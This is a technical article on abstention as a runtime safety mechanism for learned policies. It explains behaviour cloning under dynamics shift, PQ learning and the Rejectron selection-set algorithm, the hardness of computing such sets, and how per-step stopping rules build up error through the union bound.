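# Abstention as a runtime safety mechanism for learned policies

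## Policies, selection sets and the decision to stop

In machine learning, abstention is the option of declining to act. Researchers first studied it for single predictions, in classifiers that may refuse an input instead of guessing, starting with Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Engineers can give the same option to a learned policy, a rule fitted to data that picks an action in every situation a robot, a car or a software agent meets. A second rule checks each situation before the policy acts, and ends the run or hands over control at the first situation it rejects. The difficulty is deciding how readily this second rule should stop the policy, because stopping too readily makes the machine useless and stopping too late fails to prevent harm.

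### A car on dry roads and on ice

A car can learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its state at each moment consists of its position, speed, heading, camera images and wheel slip. An action is a steering angle and a pressure on the brake or throttle. A policy maps the current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The horizon H is the maximum number of steps in a run, so a ten-second turn at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 100. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 in the lane and 1 outside it, and C_max is an upper bound on the total cost of a run.

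The remaining component is the dynamics, which give the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Ice on a road changes the dynamics without changing the policy or the costs. A turn of the wheel that would turn the car on dry asphalt can, at the same speed, leave it sliding straight ahead on ice.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, set up the problem this way. Their training environment M and test environment N share states, actions, costs and horizon, but their dynamics may differ arbitrarily. The demonstrations with recorded actions come from M. The basic version assumes that the same expert policy acts in both environments. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a human driver who slows down after a radio warning of ice fits the model only if the warning is part of the state.

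### Copying an expert, and drifting away from the copy

The simplest way to get a policy out of recordings is behaviour cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning: collect pairs of states and expert actions, choose a model, choose a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and minimise it. Nobody has to write down what good driving is, and the car does not have to learn by crashing. The method is in heavy use. It trains the large vision-language-action models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and nearly all of these now predict a short sequence of actions at a time, a practice called action chunking, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

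Training scores the policy on states the expert visited, but deployment runs it on states its own actions bring about. Suppose the car drifts half a metre towards the verge. If the human driver never drifted, no recording shows how to steer back. The policy's next action is then close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car even further from the states in the recordings. This compounding error is why a low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution. According to *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters.

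*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for how errors compound. If a policy has probability ε of taking a wrong action at each step, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers then incurs a loss on all H−t+1 remaining steps of a run of length H. Suppose ε is 0.001, H is 100, and each step off course adds a loss of 1. A policy that recovered at once from each error would lose 0.1 on average. One that never recovers would lose about 4.9, and doubling the length of the run would almost quadruple that loss. In general, the extra loss is at most H²ε, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the loss does grow with the square of the horizon. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act,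 asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and retrains the learner on the answers. This works well when an expert is available during training.

Recent theory is kinder to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. For an expert whose actions involve no randomness, they proved that the shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

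8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| the number of policies in the learner's class and n the number of demonstrated runs. The horizon does not appear. It can come back through R, if every step can earn a full unit of reward, or through |Π|, if the policy uses separate parameters at each step. The theorem also needs the expert to be one of the policies in the class.

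The results are less settled for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs stable, smooth control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in execution, as the horizon grows, than on the expert's own states. Foster's bound does not apply because it requires matching the expert in a sense that is impossible when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous. These problems are worst cases, however. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, regret did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot, which also had continuous actions, and Lazzati and colleagues found that action chunking reduces compounding error in practice. The important condition here, which both the positive and negative results assume, is that the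 dynamics at deployment are the same as in the demonstrations.

### Why more dry-road data does not help

A shift in dynamics creates a different problem, which more data does not reduce. Two expert drivers might behave identically in every state that can occur on a dry road, but in a skid, a state that only N contains, one steers into the slide and the other brakes. Recordings from M, even infinitely many, look the same whichever driver made them. If a learned policy steers into the slide with probability p and otherwise brakes, and the wrong action incurs a loss of 1, its expected loss is 1−p when the steering driver is the true expert and p when the braking driver is. One of these values is at least one half for any learning algorithm, because the data cannot distinguish the two drivers.

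Goel and colleagues make the general point that if the states the expert visits in M and in N do not overlap, even infinite labelled data from M cannot determine the expert's actions in N. Single predictions face the same obstacle. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem that, on certain problems, a standard learner with no sample from the new distribution cannot reach an error tolerance below one half, however much data it has from the old one, even though the correct labelling rule is the same for both. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A system that learned to spot abnormal lungs from scans taken before 2019 had no COVID-19 cases to learn from, and may miss them.

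A cloned policy might still act correctly on ice, since neural networks often generalize sensibly beyond their training data, but this is not guaranteed. A guarantee requires assuming something about how the new environment resembles the old one, getting expert actions from the new environment, or letting the policy decline to act in some states.

### Selection sets and their error rates

A selective classifier allows abstention on single predictions. It consists of a predictor h, which assigns a label to any input, and a selection set S of inputs. The classifier outputs h(x) if an input x is in S and rejects x otherwise.

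The usual way to choose S is to give each prediction a confidence score and accept those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and usually lowers the error rate among accepted inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the curve of error rate against coverage as the standard performance profile of a selective classifier. Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, instead builds S from disagreements between classifiers.

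Three rates describe the result, and two of them are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, rejects 200 and gets 8 of the other 800 wrong. Its rejection rate is 20%. Its accepted errors are 0.8% of all inputs but 1% of accepted inputs. The gap looks like pedantry until rejections become frequent, as they do for a second classifier that rejects 990 inputs and gets 5 of the remaining 10 wrong:

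| Rate | 200 rejected, 8 accepted errors | 990 rejected, 5 accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected inputs, among all inputs | 20% | 99% |
| Accepted errors, among all inputs | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Accepted errors, among accepted inputs | 1% | 50% |

The second classifier is better on the middle row, but the bottom row shows that at most half of the answers it gives are right. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the middle quantity generalized risk and the bottom one selective risk, and finds a use for each. Selective risk is the relevant measure for a patient whose scan the system has accepted. Generalized risk, the chance that an arbitrary input ends in an undetected error, is better for comparing whole systems across many thresholds. The guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues bound the error rate among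 all inputs, so the bound can be small even when accuracy is poor on the few inputs the system accepts.

Each of these rates also holds only for a particular distribution of inputs. A classifier that rejects 1% of scans from before 2019 may reject half of the scans from 2020.

### From a set to a stopping rule

For a policy, the direct translation is to let S be a set of states and end the run at the first state outside it. In the car example, S might contain every state in which the wheels slip less than some limit. A stopping rule can be more general and use the whole run so far, for example by stopping when small doubts have added up over many steps, even if none was alarming alone. It cannot use information from the future, so "stop one second before the crash" is not a valid rule. Formally, the decision at step h may depend on the current state and all earlier states and actions, but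 not on the action at step h or anything later.

A policy together with such a rule is a selective policy. Goel and colleagues judge it by two numbers, each tied to one environment:

- The stopping rate in M is the probability that the policy, running in the training environment, stops at any step before the end.
- The stopped regret in N is the policy's expected cost before it stops in the test environment, minus the expert's expected cost there under the same stopping rule.

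Stopped regret and stopping rate are each easy to bring to zero on their own. A car that never leaves its parking space has a stopped regret of zero, since it incurs no cost before stopping, but its stopping rate is 100%. A car with no stopping rule has a stopping rate of zero, but its regret on ice can be as high as C_max. A useful policy must therefore be both complete, meaning that it rarely stops in M, and sound, meaning that its stopped regret in N is small. Goel and colleagues require both numbers to be at most a chosen ε.

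The limit on stopping applies in M, where the danger is smallest, because a limit in N would be impossible to meet in general. If every road in N is a sheet of ice, stopping in every run may be correct, and the argument about the two drivers shows that no rule could guarantee both continued driving and low costs. Completeness in M rules out a car that never leaves its parking space, but it doesn't guarantee any amount of useful driving in N. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift can make their policy stop in nearly every run.

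Soundness has two gaps of its own. It compares the policy with the expert but does not assume the expert drives well, so a faithful copy of a reckless driver counts as sound. It also ignores any harm that occurs after the policy stops, so a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway is treated as having done no further harm. This is acceptable for a robot arm that can simply freeze, but much less so for a vehicle in traffic.

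Both requirements apply to the run as a whole. The stopping rate includes runs stopped at any of the H steps, so a rule that rarely rejects any single state can still stop a large share of long runs.

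## A selection set for single predictions: Rejectron

A classifier can keep both its errors and its needless rejections low under any change in its inputs if it receives a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting before selecting which to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2020 with Rejectron, an algorithm that searches for other classifiers and rejects the inputs on which any of them disagrees with the original.

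### The PQ model

Their model, PQ learning, is named after two distributions of inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled examples from the test distribution Q. In a hospital, the examples from P might be lung scans from before 2019, labelled by a radiologist, and those from Q might be unlabelled scans from 2020. P and Q can differ in any way and need not overlap. However, the correct label of each input must stay the same, and the rule f that gives these labels must belong to a known class C of classifiers. The model therefore covers new kinds of scan but not a change in what counts as abnormal.

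The learner outputs a classifier h and a selection set S. With probability at least 1−δ, both of these rates must be at most a chosen ε:

- The error rate on Q is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly.
- The rejection rate on P is the probability that an input from P lies outside S.

Errors are counted in the test environment and rejections in the training environment. Goel and colleagues use the same pairing in their two conditions on policies.

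### Finding rivals that fit the training data

An input is risky if the training data leave its label open, so that two classifiers in C fit every training example and still disagree about that input. The obvious response is to reject all such inputs. But Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, where OOD means out-of-distribution, point out that this can mean rejecting the whole test set even when P and Q are identical. Rejectron is more sparing, and rejects only where a single rival disagrees with h on many test inputs at once:

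1. Fit h to the labelled training examples. Since f is in C, some classifier in C makes no training errors, so h makes none either. At the start, S contains every possible input.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on all n training inputs, find the rival c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still in S.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test batch, remove from S every input on which they differ, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and output h and S.

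Step 3 removes a whole region, including unseen inputs, so S also applies to future inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Ordinary training software can carry out step 2, at least in principle, using an artificial data set. This set contains n+1 copies of each training example, and one copy of each accepted test input labelled with the opposite of h's answer. A classifier with the fewest errors on this data set is the rival that step 2 needs. A mismatch on a single training input adds n+1 errors, which is more than the classifier could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs.

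Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the approach with intervals on a line, where the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. Suppose the training inputs 40 and 50 have label 1, while 10, 20, 70 and 80 have label 0, and h is the interval from 40 to 50. The true interval must begin in the gap between 20 and 40 and end in the gap between 50 and 70. Of the intervals that fit the training data, the one that disagrees most with h stretches from just above 20 to just below 70. If enough test inputs fall in the two gaps, Rejectron rejects both gaps. No interval that fits the training data then disagrees with h on the remaining inputs, so h makes no errors on them.

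The harder case has no positive training examples. Here h might label everything 0, and the true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Suppose there are 50 gaps and 1,000 test inputs, with 300 in one gap, 80 in another and at most 40 in each of the rest. With ε at 5%, Rejectron rejects the gap with 300 inputs, then the gap with 80, and then stops. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so h makes at most 40 errors on the 620 accepted inputs. Rejecting every input whose label the training data don't determine would mean rejecting all 1,000.

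### The guarantee and its price

Errors stay low because f is a possible rival. It agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with h exactly where h is wrong. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch inside S, step 2 would have found f or a rival with more disagreements, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron probably rejects few new inputs from P. No rival differs from h on any of the n training inputs, so S contains all of them. A fairly simple set that contains n random inputs from P probably contains most of P. Each extra rival weakens this inference by making S more complicated, and a more complicated set can fit around the training inputs by chance.

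How much it weakens depends on the flexibility of C, which its VC dimension d measures. This is the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2: an interval can cover both, either or neither of two points, but it cannot cover the outer two of three points and miss the middle one. Ignoring logarithms, the rejection rate on P is at most about d/(nε). A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors and more rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n). In full, with probability at least 1−δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

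ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals with δ at 5%, the limits are 26% on errors and 13% on rejections with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples. With a million of each, they fall to 3.1% and 1.5%.

Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, needs much less data. Its error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can close this gap for every class, and their construction shows why. Let P be uniform over the integers from 1 to 40,000 and Q uniform over the first 200. The correct rule labels one of those 200 numbers 1 and everything else 0. A training set of 5,000 draws from P includes only about 24 of the 200 numbers, so it usually misses the one labeled 1.

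The learner must either reject or label the other 176. Rejecting them gives a rejection rate of 176/40,000, or 0.44%, on P. Labelling them all 0 gives an error rate of 1/200 on Q if the special number is among them, which also averages 0.44%. Rejecting some and labelling the rest 0 gives the same total of rejections and errors, and labelling them all 1 is far worse. More unlabelled data would not help, because Q is the same whichever number is special. If Q were equal to P, labelling them all 0 would give an error rate of at most 1/40,000, so the shift makes the same mistake 200 times as common.

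The guarantee also weakens quickly if no classifier in C is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η on both distributions, then for some classes no algorithm can get the sum of its error and rejection rates below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%. The upper bounds proved for Rejectron are much looser. With η at 1% and unlimited data, they allow an error rate of 30% and a rejection rate of 57%.

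### Who and what gets rejected

A hospital in 2020 cares about how many of its current scans the system rejects. PQ learning sets no limit on that, for the same reason that no rule can promise to keep a car driving on ice: if every new scan shows an unfamiliar disease, rejecting them all may be right. The rejection rate on Q does, however, satisfy

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

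TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound holds because one can produce an input from Q by drawing an input from P and changing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the resulting input is rejected, either the original input from P was also rejected or the input was changed.

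This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that learned to recognise edible mushrooms from 100 equally common species and is then used in a forest with ten equally common species, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the bound allows a rejection rate of 91% in the forest even if S accepts everything in P. But such an S rejects at most 10% of the mushrooms there, because it accepts all nine familiar species. A second bound is tighter in cases like this. Inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P add at most Λ times the rejection rate on P to the rejection rate on Q. Familiar species are ten times as common in the forest as in training, so if S rejects 1% of P, they add at most 10 percentage points.

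Rejections fall mostly on inputs that the training data lack, and these can come from a particular group of people. Commercial systems that infer gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they learned from light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues say that PQ learning should not be used in such cases, because uneven rejection can also do harm. They would prefer a more diverse training set, even at greater expense, or in some cases no machine learning at all. They also warn that designers could use a reject option instead of collecting representative data, that it can withhold correct answers, and that it can single out people who would rather stay anonymous. The guarantee does not prevent uneven rejection, because it limits the rejection rate only over P as a whole. If a group makes up 1% of P, a system could reject every member of the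 group and no one else, and its rejection rate would be 1%.

### One mistake, repeated thousands of times

Unlabelled test data is most clearly needed when someone is trying to defeat the classifier. Suppose a filter for explicit images is wrong about one image in a thousand. A spammer who finds one of these can send it thousands of times with trivial changes, raising the error rate on incoming images from 0.1% to almost 100%. A selection set fixed in advance does not help if it accepts that image, which may look much like the training data. In a batch of test inputs, however, the copies are detectable because there are so many of them. The correct rule agrees with every training label but disagrees with h on all the copies, so Rejectron cannot stop while it still accepts a large share of copies.

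The theory allows for an adversary who knows the training data, h, f and the algorithm's code, and who can replace any of the test inputs with anything. With high probability, the error rate on the resulting batch and the rejection rate for inputs that the adversary left alone both stay within about √(d/n). The adversary acts after the learner has chosen h but before it chooses S. This order matters because an adversary who could add inputs later could repeat any error that S still accepts. The method therefore suits work that arrives in batches, such as a daily check of uploaded images that flags the rejected ones for inspection.

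Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. Their training set held 56,000 images of the lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t. They made two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half of each set was new lower-case letters from the same source. In the first test set, the other half was capital versions of the same letters. In the second, they imitated the spammer by taking, for each letter, the first image that the classifier got wrong and making 3,000 copies, each with a slight change to one pixel.

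The experiments used a simple form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels. The full variant looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It works with any number of classes and any separately trained h, but the search is harder and it may reject inputs unnecessarily. The simple form needs only one round, in which it trains a model to tell training images from test images and rejects the images that look most like test images. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters, and the error rate among accepted images was low.

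The experiment also tested SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in reject option that does not use unlabelled test inputs. It handled the capitals well, with an error rate of 0.81% after rejecting 46% of that test set. On the test set with repeated mistakes, it rejected only 24% and had an error rate of 77%. The 77% may cover only the copies of the mistakes, since these can have made up at most about two-thirds of the accepted images. Either way, SelectiveNet failed on the attack that unlabelled data can expose. The experiment was a proof of concept with easily separable shifts, and it did not test the full algorithm with repeated rounds.

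### Paying a fixed price to abstain

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately, but in many applications the loss from a rejection is known, such as a second doctor's time. Kalai and Kanade assign a loss of 1 to each error and a fixed loss α to each abstention, and try to minimise the average loss on the test batch. Their method, min-max abstention, assumes that any classifier that fits the training data could be the true one. It then chooses the abstentions that minimise the largest average loss across these classifiers.

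Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. On 800 of them, all classifiers that fit the training data agree with h. Another 100 form a tight cluster, and some rivals disagree with h on the entire cluster. On the last 100, which are scattered, a rival can disagree with h on any ten but no more. Predicting on everything risks 110 errors. The best choice depends on the price:

| Price α | Cluster of 100 | Scattered 100 | Worst-case total |
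|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | abstain, cost 5 | abstain, cost 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | abstain, cost 20 | predict, up to 10 errors | 30 |
| above 1 | predict, up to 100 errors | predict, up to 10 errors | 110 |

The expected average charge is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

If 10% of test inputs come from regions that P never covers and the rest look like P, a penalty of 0.2 per abstention makes the first term 2%. For intervals with a million examples, the second term is 0.009%. The second term shrinks at the fast rate of ordinary learning because the method counts only abstentions on the test batch and does not separately limit rejections on P. The lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues therefore does not apply.

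A large distance between P and Q is not always a reason to abstain. If P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and Q on those from 0 to ½, the total variation distance is ½, yet the error rate can at most double. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of P is wrong on at most 2% of Q, so the loss from predicting everywhere is much less than the 10% that the first term allows when α is 0.2. Kalai and Kanade prove a sharper bound that accounts for this. The main practical difficulty is setting α, because the result requires knowing in advance how bad an abstention is relative to an error, and assumes that this is the same for every input.

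### What it takes to compute the set

Rejectron assumes software that can find the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any data set. Doing this is NP-hard for many simple classes, so later research has looked for methods that need less computation. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a reliable learner is enough. This is a weaker tool that must avoid false positives (or false negatives) even when the labels are noisy. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by h's prediction and then, in each part, trains classifiers to pick out test inputs that clearly do not come from P. They also proved the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner.

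This equivalence suggests that PQ learning is hard even for some simple rules, such as conjunctions, which require several conditions to hold at once (fever and cough and no rash, for example). Ordinary learning of conjunctions is easy, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also yield an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join many conjunctions with "or". Nobody had found such a learner in decades of trying. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time learner for DNF formulas exists, under the assumption that solving noisy linear equations, a problem from cryptography, is sufficiently hard. Under the same assumption, efficient PQ learning of conjunctions is impossible when P can be any distribution.

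The most productive way around this has been to assume that P has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian, while leaving Q arbitrary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such PQ algorithms whose running time, for a fixed ε, is polynomial in the number of input features. They cover several classes of classifiers, including halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary. The procedure looks for a polynomial in the features whose average squared value is much larger on the test batch than under P. It rejects the region where the squared value is extreme, which contains almost only out-of-place inputs, and repeats the search.

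Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improved on this by comparing such averages separately for the inputs that h labels 1 and the inputs it labels 0. For DNF formulas of size s over d uniformly random yes-or-no features, this reduces the running time from d raised to roughly √s to d raised to roughly log² s, which is nearly as fast as ordinary learning.

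The same line of research has made abstention more tolerant of small shifts. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) is a coarser model in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. The learner must accept when P and Q are identical, and its classifier must be accurate whenever it accepts. Early TDS algorithms could reject an entire test set over a shift much smaller than the error rate they allowed. Goel, Shetty and colleagues built versions that still accept when the total variation distance between P and Q is of the same order as ε, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this tolerance to more classes.

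For arbitrary P, judging a whole test set is no easier than judging each input. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to convert any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. Known hardness results for PQ learning, including one for halfspaces, therefore apply to TDS learning. They also showed that, without any assumption about P, a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently if it can request labels for training-type inputs it chooses before seeing the test batch.

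Even when P is Gaussian, a convenient case, *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) proves that PQ and TDS learning can be much harder than reliable learning, at least for algorithms that use the data only through statistical averages.

None of these proofs covers large neural networks, and practitioners have had to adapt the idea for them. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three obstacles to using Rejectron directly: it handles only two classes, its copying trick needs about n² examples per round, and nothing stops the rivals from overfitting. Their version, Detectron, replaces the copies with a weight on disagreement so small that disagreeing on the entire test batch counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. It also uses a loss that rewards disagreement when there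 are many classes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) has since proposed a different loss, which matters only when there are more than two classes.

To allow for overfitting, Detectron trains a second group of rivals to disagree with h on fresh inputs from P. If the first group disagrees with h on many more test inputs than the second does on the fresh ones, the test data have probably shifted in a way that affects h. Ginsberg and colleagues found that this detected shifts better than existing methods, particularly with as few as ten test inputs. Detectron tests the batch as a whole, so it can show that a model needs retraining, but unlike Rejectron it does not limit errors among the inputs the model accepts.

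## Applying the selection set at every step

The simplest way to build a stopping rule is to run Rejectron once per step, giving each step its own selection set, and to stop at the first state outside the set for its step. Goel and colleagues analyse this construction as a baseline. It gives a guarantee for whole runs in both environments, but the number of demonstrations it requires grows with the square of the horizon, because small error rates at each step add up over a long run.

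### From one step to two hundred

Suppose each selection set wrongly rejects 1% of the states it checks, and a run has 200 steps. If the rejections are independent, the policy stops early in 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of runs. If the same 1% of runs contains all the rejections, it stops early in only 1% of runs. If every run contains exactly two rejections, it never finishes a run.

The union bound holds in every case, and it limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 200%, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway. To guarantee a stopping rate of at most 5% this way, the rate at each step must fall to 0.025%.

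| Pattern of rejections over 200 steps | Runs stopped, at 1% per step | Runs stopped, at 0.025% per step |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 1% | 0.025% |
| Independent | 87% | 4.9% |
| Spread over as many runs as possible | 100% | 5% |
| Union bound | 200% | 5% |

At the lower rate, the union bound is almost exact for independent rejections but 200 times too high for rejections that coincide.

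*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) considers a stronger guarantee, in which the 1% limit holds at every step among the runs that have survived to that step. This gives a somewhat better total, because the 87% is then an upper limit whether or not the rejections are independent.

### One selector for each step

Goel and colleagues assume two possible actions and a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. They start from any policy in the class that agrees with every demonstration. To build the set for step 50, they give Rejectron the states that the expert reached at step 50 in M, labelled with the expert's actions. The unlabelled batch contains step-50 states, half from M and half from N.

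The half from M is there because Rejectron limits errors only on the distribution that supplies its unlabelled batch. Errors in M matter too, since an undetected mistake on a dry road can take the car to an unfamiliar state, where it then stops. Mixing the batches is a general device from Goldwasser and colleagues. If accepted errors make up at most a share γ of the mixture, they make up at most 2γ of either half, because all of them could fall in the same half. With a tolerance of γ, each step therefore has three limits:

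- The set rejects at most a share γ of the expert's states in M.
- The policy makes accepted errors on at most 2γ of the expert's states in M.
- The policy makes accepted errors on at most 2γ of the expert's states in N.

An unlucky sample can produce a set that violates these limits, so each set must satisfy them with probability at least 1−δ/H. By the union bound, all H sets then satisfy them with probability at least 1−δ. Using δ/H instead of δ increases the required sample size only slightly, because the sample size depends on δ only through a logarithm.

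### Two cars with the same luck

All three limits concern states that the expert visits, but the deployed policy's own actions determine which states it reaches. If the set at step 50 accepts a state where the policy makes a mistake, the later sets might reject every state the car reaches afterward or none of them, and the limits don't cover either case.

Goel and colleagues close this gap with a prefix-coupling lemma, which lets them treat the policy's run and the expert's run as identical until the first disagreement. To see why the lemma holds, suppose the policy and the expert drive two copies of the same car from the same starting state. As long as the cars have the same history and both drivers choose the same action, a single random draw determines what happens next to both cars, such as whether a gust of wind hits them. Sharing the draws is valid because each car on its own still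 meets gusts with the correct probabilities.

The cars then stay in the same state through the first step at which the drivers choose different actions, because those actions can only separate them afterwards. The stopping rule uses only the current state and the earlier history, so it makes the same decision for both cars through that step.

An event therefore has the same probability under both drivers if it depends only on the run up to the first disagreement or the stop, whichever comes first. This lemma holds in any environment, including M and N. For example, it covers the event that the policy makes its first mistake at step 50 and no set has rejected a state by then. It does not cover the event that the car is in a ditch at step 60.

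The lemma also makes it easier to count runs with a mistake than to count individual mistakes. Suppose 1% of the expert's runs contain a single state in which the policy would have acted differently. On its own runs, the policy may never recover from that mistake and so make up to 200 in a run. It averages 0.01 mistakes per run on the expert's runs and could average as many as 2 on its own, but the share of runs with at least one mistake is 1% in both cases. Foster and colleagues used this equality to remove the horizon from their bound for behaviour cloning.

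### Adding up the steps

To bound the stopping rate in M, consider the first step at which the policy either meets a rejected state or makes an accepted mistake. Every run that stops has such a step. Up to that step the policy's run matches the expert's, so the state there is one that the expert also visits, and the limits apply. The probability of a rejection at a given step is at most γ, and the probability of an accepted mistake is at most 2γ. Adding these over H steps gives

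stopping rate in M ≤ 3Hγ.

Two-thirds of this bound comes from mistakes, because the proof treats every run with an accepted mistake as if it later stopped.

In N, the policy and the expert incur the same cost before the stop unless the policy makes an accepted mistake first. In that case their costs differ by at most C_max. An accepted mistake has a probability of at most 2γ at each step, so

stopped regret in N ≤ 2 · C_max · Hγ.

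Rejections in N do not appear in this bound, since stopped regret ignores everything after the stop.

Suppose H is 200, the target for both quantities is 5%, and the only possible cost is 1 for a crash, so C_max is 1. The first bound requires γ to be at most 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, so each set may wrongly reject at most one in 12,000 of the expert's states in M. With that γ, the second bound limits stopped regret to about 0.033. If C_max were 10, the second bound would be the stricter one, and γ could be at most 0.0000125.

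### The price in demonstrations

To reach a tolerance of γ at one step, Rejectron needs on the order of log|Π|/γ² examples, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The two bounds require γ to be roughly ε/(H · C_max), where ε is the target for both quantities. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, and assuming C_max is at least 1, the number of runs required from each environment is therefore

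H² · C_max² · log|Π| / ε².

Each run supplies one example for every step, so the H selectors can share the same runs. Doubling the length of a run quadruples the number of runs required if C_max stays the same. If every step can incur a full unit of cost, C_max also doubles, and the number of runs required grows sixteenfold.

The explicit bound of Goldwasser and colleagues lets us quantify this for a very simple class of policies, which brake when one sensor reading lies inside some interval and otherwise keep going. With a target of 5%, C_max at 1 and δ at 5%, the bound requires about 2.5 million labelled runs when H is 1 and about 170 billion when H is 200. The constants are loose, so the true requirement may be far lower, but most of the increase comes from the factor H², which rises from 1 to 40,000.

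One factor of H comes from the union bound, which makes γ smaller in proportion to the horizon. The other comes from Rejectron's sample requirement, which grows as 1/γ² instead of 1/γ. In ordinary learning, the same argument would add only one factor of H.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules out fixing this in general with a better learner at each step. But the bound concerns single predictions and does not imply that the number of runs must grow with H². Goel and colleagues avoid this growth with SeqRejectron, which compares policies over entire runs.

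### When the union bound is wasteful

The union bound is close to the actual probability that a run contains a failure when different steps fail for different reasons and few runs contain more than one failure. This can happen if a policy has a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues note that learning such policies from recordings alone can require a number of runs that grows with H² if every step can also earn a full unit of reward.

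Most learned policies instead use one neural network for all steps, so one gap in its training often affects many steps of the same run. If no demonstration includes gravel and the car takes 30 steps to cross a gravel road, the union bound adds up the chances of rejection at all 30 steps, although the car can only stop once. The bound can overestimate the true rejection rate by a factor of up to H, since the chance of at least one rejection is at least the chance at the step where rejection is most likely.

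In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in 18 steps. Their monitor raises an alarm during generation if the picture seems likely to reproduce a training image. They allowed false alarms in 5% of harmless runs and compared two ways of setting the threshold. Dividing the 5% equally among the steps produced false alarms in only about 2% of harmless runs, because the scores at neighbouring steps were strongly dependent. Setting one threshold from the highest score in each run produced false alarms in 4.4% or 5.0%, depending on the signal used. Both methods caught over 99% of the copied images, but the single threshold tended to catch them earlier.

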